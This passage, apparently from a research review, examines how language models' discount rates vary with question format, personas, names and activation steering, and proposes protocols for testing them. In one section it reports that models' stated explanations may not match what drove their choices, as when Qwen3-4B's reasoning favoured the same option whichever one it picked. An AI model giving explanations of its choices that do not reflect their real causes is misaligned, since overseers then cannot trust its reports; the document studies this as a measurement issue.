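Having the models reason before answering changed the results again. The number of switching points fell from 26 to 10 for Qwen3-4B and rose from 8 to 12 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week. It had mentioned possible inflation when it refused $85. In the role of a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but accepted the delayed amount when it was $925. Oddly, its reasoning favoured the $47 both times. The abrupt switch itself is normal at a temperature of zero, because any chooser without noise switches at some particular dollar.

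People may also be inconsistent on this search. Rios-Sialer and colleagues contrast the models' variable switching points with human consistency above 90%, but that figure comes from the questionnaire, on which the language models also scored about 90%. Without human results from the search, the comparison does not show that people are more stable.

### Claude under three sets of questions

Results for Claude also differ between experiments. Its k of 0.0016 in the Kirby results means it must have chosen the sooner reward in at least two of the three questions like $67 today or $75 in 119 days, where waiting earns about 41% a year. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, no Claude model had a break-even rate above 14% at any delay. The cause of the gap is unclear, because the Kirby results don't identify the version of Claude and the two prompts also differ in other ways. Still, two researchers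 who each used only one of these formats would have reported rates that differed several-fold.

Two studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 by name, which allows a closer comparison. Fish and colleagues estimated its discount rate at 5.5%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 language models, including Haiku, to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The larger sum ranged from $100,000 to $500,000, equivalent to growth of 18% to 40% a year, so a chooser with a discount rate of 5.5% should always wait. The table shows the share of choices for the later sum when the prompt set no deadline, based on 48 prompts in each order.

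| Language model | Sooner option listed first | Later option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Haiku and Sonnet mostly chose whichever option was presented second. Haiku might have a higher discount rate over ten years, which is longer than any delay Fish and colleagues tested, but a higher rate would make it choose the later option less often in both orders. The other three language models kept their preference for the later option. Sensitivity to question format therefore varies between language models, even those from the same company, so a researcher has to test for it in each one.

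The same experiment placed the choice in eight different scenarios, such as deciding as the head of a household or as part of a committee. The share of choices for the later reward varied by more than 20 percentage points between scenarios for some language models and barely changed for others.

### Thirty-six names

The best evidence for stability comes from Fish and colleagues. They added a sentence with the user's name to their usual question and repeated the experiment with 36 names on six language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used a single delay, which they give as one month in the description of the design and one year in the results.

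An analysis of variance divides the spread in a set of numbers among its possible sources. It attributed 97.9% of the spread in the estimated rates to the choice of language model and 0.31% to the name, no more than chance would produce. Nine names were typical of each of four groups: white women, white men, African-American women and African-American men. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the only model to show a significant difference between these groups, and that difference was by gender.

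Adding a name is a mild test, however. The amounts, dates, role and request for an explanation stay the same, so there is little reason to expect the language model to answer differently. The experiment shows that changing a few words of the prompt does not always shift the estimates much, but it does not show that they would hold with a new response format or a postponed sooner payment.

The 97.9% figure also depends on which language models the researchers chose. In the main experiment, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate at one year was 12.0%, while the other five ranged from 3.4% to 5.7%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview accounts for 78% of the variance among the six. Without it, and with the remaining variation unchanged, the share due to the choice of language model would be about 79%, or about 44% using the one-month rates. The names would still have no significant effect, but the contrast would be smaller.

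### Instructions and personas

Mazyaki and colleagues tried to shift the answers by telling 12 language models to be future-oriented or present-oriented before showing them the eight-question list described earlier. The list offers 20 cents in four weeks or a sum in one week that falls from 20 cents to 13 cents. They converted each switching point into a discount factor, the value of a payment relative to one made three weeks earlier. The list could measure a difference of at most 0.33 between the two instructions, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini, which both reason before answering, came close to that difference. GPT-4o discounted more heavily when told to be future-oriented.

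The list is too coarse to show that the other language models ignored the instruction. If a model prefers 20 cents sooner to 20 cents later, but prefers 20 cents later to 19 cents sooner, its break-even rate could be anywhere between zero and 144% a year. An instruction could therefore raise that rate from 5% to 100% without changing the model's answers.

Roles affected the same two language models. Both became more patient as a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster, and both favoured later rewards when told to act as an AI agent. No language model changed its choices based on whether the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United States.

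These shifts differ from format effects because the prompt changes whose preferences the model is meant to express. A language model that becomes more patient when told to value the future is following instructions, and its rate under the standard prompt is a default that users can change. The heroin-user persona is less reassuring because the direction of its effect depended on the measure. For Qwen3-8B, it raised k on the questionnaire from 0.0016 to 0.0025 but lowered the median k in the search from 0.057 to 0.002. Those medians come from only eight and nine switching points, possibly from different questions. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first in this role, it chose the later reward in 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote about delaying gratification as part of recovery, whereas actual heroin users are less patient than controls.

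### Reward size and framing

The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that language models share several framing effects with people. These include the magnitude effect (more patience with larger rewards), the sign effect (different discount rates for gains and losses) and the hidden-zero effect, in which explicitly mentioning a payment of zero can change the choice. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) gives the example of someone who is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If the first option is reworded as "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", that person will prefer the £120. Adding "£0 today" to the other option has no such effect.

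The hidden-zero effect conflicts with every discounted utility model, because the payments and dates are the same in both versions of the question. The magnitude effect is compatible with some of these models if utility has the right curve, but a discount rate fitted with linear value then holds only for rewards of the size tested. The preprint's other main result was that language models discounted exponentially, where people discount hyperbolically. An exponential curve may therefore describe the choices at each reward size but need a different rate for each.

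The Kirby questionnaire can test for a magnitude effect because it contains nine small, nine medium and nine large later rewards. *Delay discounting is associated with the fractional amplitude of low-frequency fluctuations*, a brain-imaging study of adolescents, calculates a separate k for each reward size and then combines the three. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report only one k per language model, so their questionnaire results don't show whether the effect occurs.

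Requiring a model to choose between two options can also create an apparent preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 language models the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends" when asking about their values. The models used one of these in 48% to 100% of their answers. Choices about money may be less ambiguous. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* let Qwen3-32B reply in a few words, and only 0.15% of the replies amounted to "it depends".

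### A protocol for checking the format

The researcher can start from the 120-question grid described earlier and change one feature at a time. A smaller grid with two delays and the rates nearest the break-even point is enough for most variants.

| What changes | Example | Expected effect on the break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Order and labels | Later option first; "x" and "y" instead of "a" and "b" | None |
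| Wording of the delay | "In 365 days" instead of "in 12 months" | None |
| Explicit zeros | "10,000 tokens today and 0 tokens in 12 months" | None |
| Form of the answer | One word; reasoning first; a "no preference" option | None |
| Method | Fixed grid; search for the switching point | None |
| Reward size | Both amounts multiplied by ten | None if value is linear |
| Role or instruction | Finance minister; "be future-oriented" | A change is legitimate, so report it separately |

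Every language model should receive every variant. The researcher can then divide the estimated rates into four parts:

rate = average + effect of language model + effect of wording + interaction + sampling error.

The interaction measures how differently a wording affects different language models, and leaving it out can hide large changes. Suppose that a new wording raises one language model's rate from 5% to 15% and lowers another's from 15% to 5%. The average effect of wording is then zero, although each rate moved by 10 percentage points. In the name experiment, each combination of name and language model had only one rate, so the analysis could not separate the interaction from sampling error. Resampling the repeated answers to each question estimates the sampling error, and any variation beyond that is due to the interaction. The researcher should also report how many percentage points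 each language model's rate moves, because a share of variance depends on which other language models are in the study.

To decide whether to report one rate or a range, the researcher can take each variant's distance from the average rate, divide it by the standard error, square the result and add up the squares. With five independent variants, sampling error alone would produce a total above 9.5 only 5% of the time. Rates of 5.0%, 5.4%, 4.8% and 5.1%, each with a standard error of 0.3 points, are compatible with a single rate of about 5%. If a fifth variant with the same standard error gives 9.0%, the total is 139, and the researcher should report a range of 4.8% to 9.0% and name the variant responsible, because the average of 5.9% does not describe any of the five. If the share of later choices in a variant does not change with the offered rate, that variant has no discount rate to include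 in the range, and the researcher should list it separately.

A stricter check is to fit the discounted utility model to choices in one format and use it to predict how often the language model chooses the later reward in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did something similar with preferences about sharing, inequality and the environment. Estimates from standard survey-style tasks did not consistently predict what language models did in games about shared resources, but preference models fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. A discount rate estimated in one format could likewise predict choices well in some formats but not others, and the researcher would then report it only for the formats where it predicts well.

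Language models can be compared even when their ranges of discount rates overlap. For example, one model's rate might range from 4% to 9% across wordings and another's from 6% to 12%. The second model is still less patient if its rate is higher under every wording.

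## Whether a fitted discount rate measures a preference

Suppose a language model passes every test so far. Its choices respond to the interest rate, one discount function predicts them at new delays, and the fitted rate barely changes when the question format does. The rate would summarize the choices well, but it may not measure patience. A chooser with no feelings about delay could give the same answers by comparing each offer with the return on a savings account, and a language model could give them by predicting what a typical person would say. Telling these explanations apart requires different questions from those used to fit the rate.

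### Patience or the market interest rate

Someone who can borrow and save at 5% a year should choose $108 in a year over $100 now, even if they are very impatient, because they can borrow $102 today and repay the loan out of the later payment. If the later payment is only $103, even a very patient person should take the $100, because it will grow to $105 in the bank. Everyone with access to that bank therefore breaks even at 5%, which is the bank's interest rate rather than a measure of their patience.

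In *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review of experiments on people, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) argue that a discount rate is meant to describe how people weigh consumption at different dates, but people need not consume a payment on the day they receive it. In the standard economic model of saving, a 20-year-old who receives an unexpected $100 spends about $5 more a year, or roughly a penny a day.

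Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. Coller and Williams (1999) argued that a break-even rate reveals the discount rate only if it falls between those two rates. Cubitt and Read (2007) showed that it may not reveal the discount rate even then. Someone who would rather consume $20 worth of goods next month than $15 worth today may still take $15 in cash today, because they can spread their spending over both dates.

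The argument assumes that people think about the interest rates at their bank when they answer. In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018) consider the alternative that people answer each question in isolation, without thinking of market rates. The evidence Cohen and colleagues review suggests that finances do affect the answers. In a panel of 1,194 Americans, Krupka and Stephens found that the return people required for waiting rose by 35 percentage points between 1972 and 1974. They attribute the rise to inflation and changing household finances, since patience is unlikely to change so much in two years. In another experiment, more than half of the people who chose an immediate cheque over a larger one two weeks later then waited over two weeks to cash it.

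A language model that switches to the later reward at an interest rate of about 5%, as several tested by Fish and colleagues did, may be comparing the offer with market interest rates on the user's behalf. That would be good advice, but it would not show how much the model or the user cares about delay. Market rates do not explain GPT-4's discount rates in 2023, which were above 100%, far higher than ordinary savings or loan rates.

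A researcher can test the market-rate explanation by stating, as a background fact, that the user can borrow and save at 2% in one version of the prompt and at 12% in another. If the break-even rate follows the stated rate, the language model is comparing the offer with the market. If the break-even rate stays at 5% in both versions, the language model may have a preference, or it may be applying a typical savings rate from its training data. The competency experiment does not test this, because its prompt includes an instruction to follow the stated rate.

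This test is easier to run on a language model than on a person, because a researcher cannot assign a person's finances. Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, needed household spending records to interpret Italians' answers after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Greater impatience and a shortage of money both make people say they would rather be paid sooner, but impatience raises their spending and a shortage lowers it.

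### How far to trust the stated reasons

Language models often explain their choices, but the explanations may not show whether a model prefers a reward simply because it comes sooner. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month, it cited access to cash, the risk of non-payment and the trouble of keeping track of the debt, all reasons that a perfectly patient adviser could also give.

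Such reasons can also produce what looks like present bias, since a fixed risk of non-payment works like a beta below 1. Suppose an adviser compares every offer with a 5% savings account and assumes a 1% chance that a delayed payment never arrives, however long the delay. The adviser needs an annual return of 18.5% to break even on a delay of one month, 6.1% for one year and 5.2% for five years.

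Gemini's explanation comes from just one of the 20 repetitions of that question, so it cannot show what drove the other answers. More generally, a model's explanation may not faithfully describe the reasoning behind its choice. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it does when they analyse the notes that language models wrote during longer business tasks. They could check this assumption against behaviour in a pricing task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's notes discussed market drifts and cycles more than GPT-5's did, and its prices closely followed the changing conditions in 10 of 12 cases, while GPT-5's adapted far less well.

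Models' explanations of their choices over time have done worse on similar checks. Qwen3-4B's reasoning favoured $47 today whether it chose that or the delayed payment. GPT-4 wrote less about risk in the languages in which it was less willing to wait.

Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the prompt so that the reason no longer applies. The prompt could say that a bank guarantees both payments and will deposit them automatically, and that the user has plenty of cash. If Gemini's stated reasons caused its choices, its break-even rate at one month should fall towards its rate at longer delays. If the rate stays the same, the explanation did not identify the cause.

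### Calculation errors that look like impatience

Enke and colleagues showed that a discounting pattern can appear without any delay. They gave 500 people 18 valuation tasks in two forms, once with a payment delayed by months and once with an immediate payment shrunk by 4% for each month instead. They chose 4% to match the monthly discounting they had estimated from the questions with real delays.

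The comparison between the forms used only the one each person saw first. With real delays, the implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year of delay. With shrunk payments, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 additional reductions, so the decline was 86% as steep even though nobody had to wait. People who undervalued or overvalued a shrunk payment also tended to do so with the matching delayed one, with a correlation of 0.34 after allowing for differences between the questions.

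Two further experiments support the same explanation. Enke and colleagues asked 645 people to value delayed payments, answer some questions twice and say how certain they were. People changed their answer 60% of the time when a question was repeated. Among answers that people felt certain about and gave consistently, the discount rate declined only 10% as steeply as among the rest. In the other experiment, people's choices became more hyperbolic when they had 25 seconds to answer and had to work out the amounts or dates from sums, such as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" for $40.

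These results concern the shape of discounting. They don't show that people have no discount rate, because the experimenters set the rate at which the payments shrank. People's average impatience could be genuine even if its decline with delay is mostly error.

The same control is easy to adapt to a language model. The researcher first fits a rate to the ordinary questions, say 5% a year, which corresponds to a reduction of 0.41% a month. The researcher then pairs each question in the 120-question grid that has an immediate sooner payment with a version that has no delay. For example, "10,000 tokens today or 10,800 tokens in 12 months" is paired with "10,000 tokens today, or 10,800 tokens reduced by 0.41% twelve times in a row, also paid today". The second option is worth about 10,280 tokens, so it is the right answer. If the starting amount is 10,300, the second option is worth about 9,800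 and the first is right. The researcher plots a break-even rate for each number of reductions and compares this curve with the one for real delays.

| With a real delay | With reductions and no delay | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rate falls as the delay grows | Rate falls by a similar amount | Calculation errors can explain the fall |
| Rate falls as the delay grows | Rate stays at 5% | Something about waiting or payment causes the fall |
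| Rate stays level | Rate falls | The choices probably rest on a rule other than the calculation |
| Rate stays level | Rate stays at 5% | The choices fit exponential discounting, but the market rate could still explain them |

The competency experiment is the closest existing substitute, although its questions still include the delay. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got a perfect score in that experiment, but its break-even rate in the ordinary questions fell by half between delays of one month and one year. An inability to calculate therefore probably doesn't explain the fall, though a language model may skip a calculation it can do.

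Among Fish and colleagues' 16 language models, those whose discount rate falls more with delay tend to answer less consistently, as people do. Between delays of one month and one year, the rate falls by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the eight models with the lowest reliability scores and 0.8 points in the other eight. The overall reliability score creates part of this relationship, because it goes down whenever the rates differ between delays. Comparing the fall with the reliability at each delay would avoid this overlap.

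### Whose preference it is

Even if a fitted discount rate reflects a genuine attitude to delay, that attitude may not be the language model's own. The model may be predicting a survey respondent's answer, choosing for a user, or expressing its own preference, and the rate means something different in each case.

One of the language models tested by Mazyaki and colleagues wrote that it had no preferences and no use for money, and that it had simulated a likely human response. This explanation has the same weaknesses as the other stated reasons described above, but other evidence shows that language models can predict human choices well. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's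 choice did.

GPT-5.4 could produce that result without wanting any kind of life, because a summary of human opinion would also be expected to predict people's choices well. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first story in a pair. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time, while a language model that always gives the majority answer will agree with a randomly picked person 70% of the time.

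If a language model simulates respondents, the noise parameter also means something different. A later share of 30% could mean that one chooser wavers, or that the language model predicts 30% of people would wait. In the second case, the gradual rise in the later share reflects differences between people, and a single discount rate describes none of them. A researcher could distinguish the two by giving each simulated respondent a different, detailed background. If the later share then becomes close to zero or one for each respondent, most of the apparent noise was variation between people.

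Human-like patterns could also come from calculation errors rather than imitation. If errors caused them, they should fade as language models improve. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. This fits imitation better, because the improvement that reduced mistakes about beliefs made answers about preferences more human.

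But copying published findings cannot be the whole explanation. Unlike people, the language models tested in *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* discounted exponentially, and they showed no sign of the decimal effect, another framing effect found in people. The preprint suggests that word associations cause the effects that do appear. In the numerical representations that language models use for words, large sums of money lie closer to words about delay and the future. A language model could therefore choose the later option more often when the sums are large, without any change in how it values time.

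When a language model chooses for a user, its discount rate is the default if the user hasn't said how patient they are. Buchanan and Foster study such defaults for risk. They point out that nobody can specify their preferences in advance for every decision they delegate, so the language model's own tendency determines the rest. All twelve language models they tested were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so models from different companies would choose different portfolios from the same investments.

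Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to show specific levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. If the same training works for time preference, developers could set the default discount rate, and the rate a researcher measures would partly reflect a design decision. The rate would still matter to users, because a default of 12% would lead a language model to turn down offers that a patient saver would want.

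A rate measured with $100 questions may not predict such advice. Fish and colleagues treat their scores mainly as a way to rank language models, and leave open whether the implied interest rate holds in other settings. They compared their efficiency-versus-equality test with measures of political bias, but ran no such comparison for patience. Cohen and colleagues report that even in people, measures of time preference and self-control almost always explain less than 5% of the variation in behaviour that involves trade-offs over time.

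The third possibility, that the rate measures the language model's own preference, is the hardest to test with money, because the model never receives any. Studies of people also use hypothetical questions, and Cohen and colleagues found little evidence that real payments systematically change the results. But people know what it is like to have money and to wait for it, so they can imagine the consequences of their choices. We have no comparable reason to trust a language model's hypothetical answer as a report of what it would do for a real reward.

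### Waiting tasks as an alternative to money

In studies of people, researchers can avoid the market-rate problem by offering things that people consume on the spot. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which people chose a snack a week ahead, then had an unexpected chance to change their minds. They chose unhealthy snacks 51% of the time in advance and 83% when they were about to eat. In most comparisons of food and money, people also discount food more steeply. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger used work instead of food. Participants who could revise their work schedules tended to push tasks further into the future, but their choices about money were much more consistent over time.

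*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or get two by waiting. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received the number of simulated minutes that had passed and answered "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting about 20 simulated minutes earned two.

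Across 19,200 runs, Gemini waited to the end in 75.9%, ate at the first step in 12.5%, and ate at a later step in 11.6%. The last group is hard to reconcile with discounting. The reward for waiting stays the same while the remaining wait gets shorter, so under all three discount functions waiting becomes more attractive with every step. An agent that discounts without noise should therefore either eat at the first step or wait to the end.

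The assigned characters explain much of the behaviour. At any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high when the prompt described a child as when it described an adult, and a character who craved sweets ate far more readily than a neutral one. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the age and the attitude to sweets, almost every run lasted to the end. Gemini was apparently playing the characters, so the results provide little evidence about its own patience. Telling Gemini to question itself at each step raised the odds of eating by 42%.

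The task also cannot produce a discount rate, because the rewards are always one and two points, the total wait never changes, and the minutes pass only in the text. Waiting is no burden to the language model unless it treats the story as real. The task's advantage is that the same chooser faces the decision repeatedly, which a test of time consistency requires.

A better version would vary the size of the later reward and the length of the wait, and would offer a reward that helps with a goal set in the prompt. For example, an agent working on a programming task could choose between 10 test runs now and 15 after it completes another stage, where the number of test runs would affect whether it succeeds. But an agent that takes the 10 may have judged that it needs them early, so the researcher would have to measure how useful test runs are at each stage before attributing the choice to impatience.

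### Evidence from inside language models

Researchers can also look for a preference in the computation that produces the choice, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did with Qwen3-4B. One of their methods was activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see which ones change the answer. Four methods identified the same region, layers 17 to 35, with a particularly strong effect in the attention component of layer 24.

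They also found that the model represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. At the boundary between the user's message and the assistant's reply, this graded representation becomes a binary signal that separates a preference for the short-term option from a preference for the long-term one.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tried to change the preference by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations. At layer 22, steering towards the long term multiplied the odds of a long-term over a short-term completion by about 3.4. Steering the other way favoured the short term and shifted open-ended answers from long-range strategy towards urgent problems. Stronger steering made the output worse. In the abstract, they call the evidence "suggestive".

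The effect of steering shows, as choices alone cannot, that the language model has an internal direction related to time that can influence what it writes. Its short-term and long-term answers are therefore not just reactions to the position of an option. Reading information from a layer would have been weaker evidence, since a simple classifier identified the preference with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26, where steering had only a weak effect.

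However, a discount function does more than influence choice. It specifies how large a later reward must be, at every delay, to be worth as much as a sooner one. Suppose steering adds 1.22 to the log-odds of the later option in every question, multiplying the odds by 3.4. The table shows the effect on an exponential chooser with a discount rate of 10% and a mu of 0.01.

| Break-even rate | Delay of 1 month | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 5 years |
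|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Steering lowers the discount rate to 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Steering adds 1.22 to every log-odds | −5.0% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

In the last row, steering generally pushes the chooser towards the later option, strongly enough at one month to make it accept a smaller amount. A researcher who tested only a one-year delay could not distinguish this from a lower discount rate. Repeating the full grid with steering would show the difference.

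Qwen3-4B's failure on the deadline questions described earlier is another reason for caution. The region is not specific to time either, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also use layers 19 to 31 to detect how reliable a chain of reasoning was, with accuracy above 95%.

Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, identified a direction in the activations of several language models that ordered their choices between lotteries. Steering a language model along this direction towards risk seeking lowered its implied discount rate, and steering it towards risk aversion raised the rate. Among people, by contrast, those who are more risk-averse tend to be more patient. The same steering had only a weak effect on how much money a language model kept for itself when dividing a sum with someone else.

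Leng and Nguyen conclude that one internal dimension governs both risk and time preferences. If so, an implied discount rate may partly measure caution about whether a later payment will arrive, the concern in Gemini's output about its $105. Curved utility is another possible explanation. It makes a chooser averse to risk, and it raises the break-even rate without changing the true discount rate, as the earlier square-root example showed. Steering could therefore change the implied rate without affecting how the language model weights time. To separate these explanations, a researcher could measure choices between immediate gambles and choices between guaranteed dated payments at each steering strength, then check whether the discount rate still changes when the fitted model allows for curvature.
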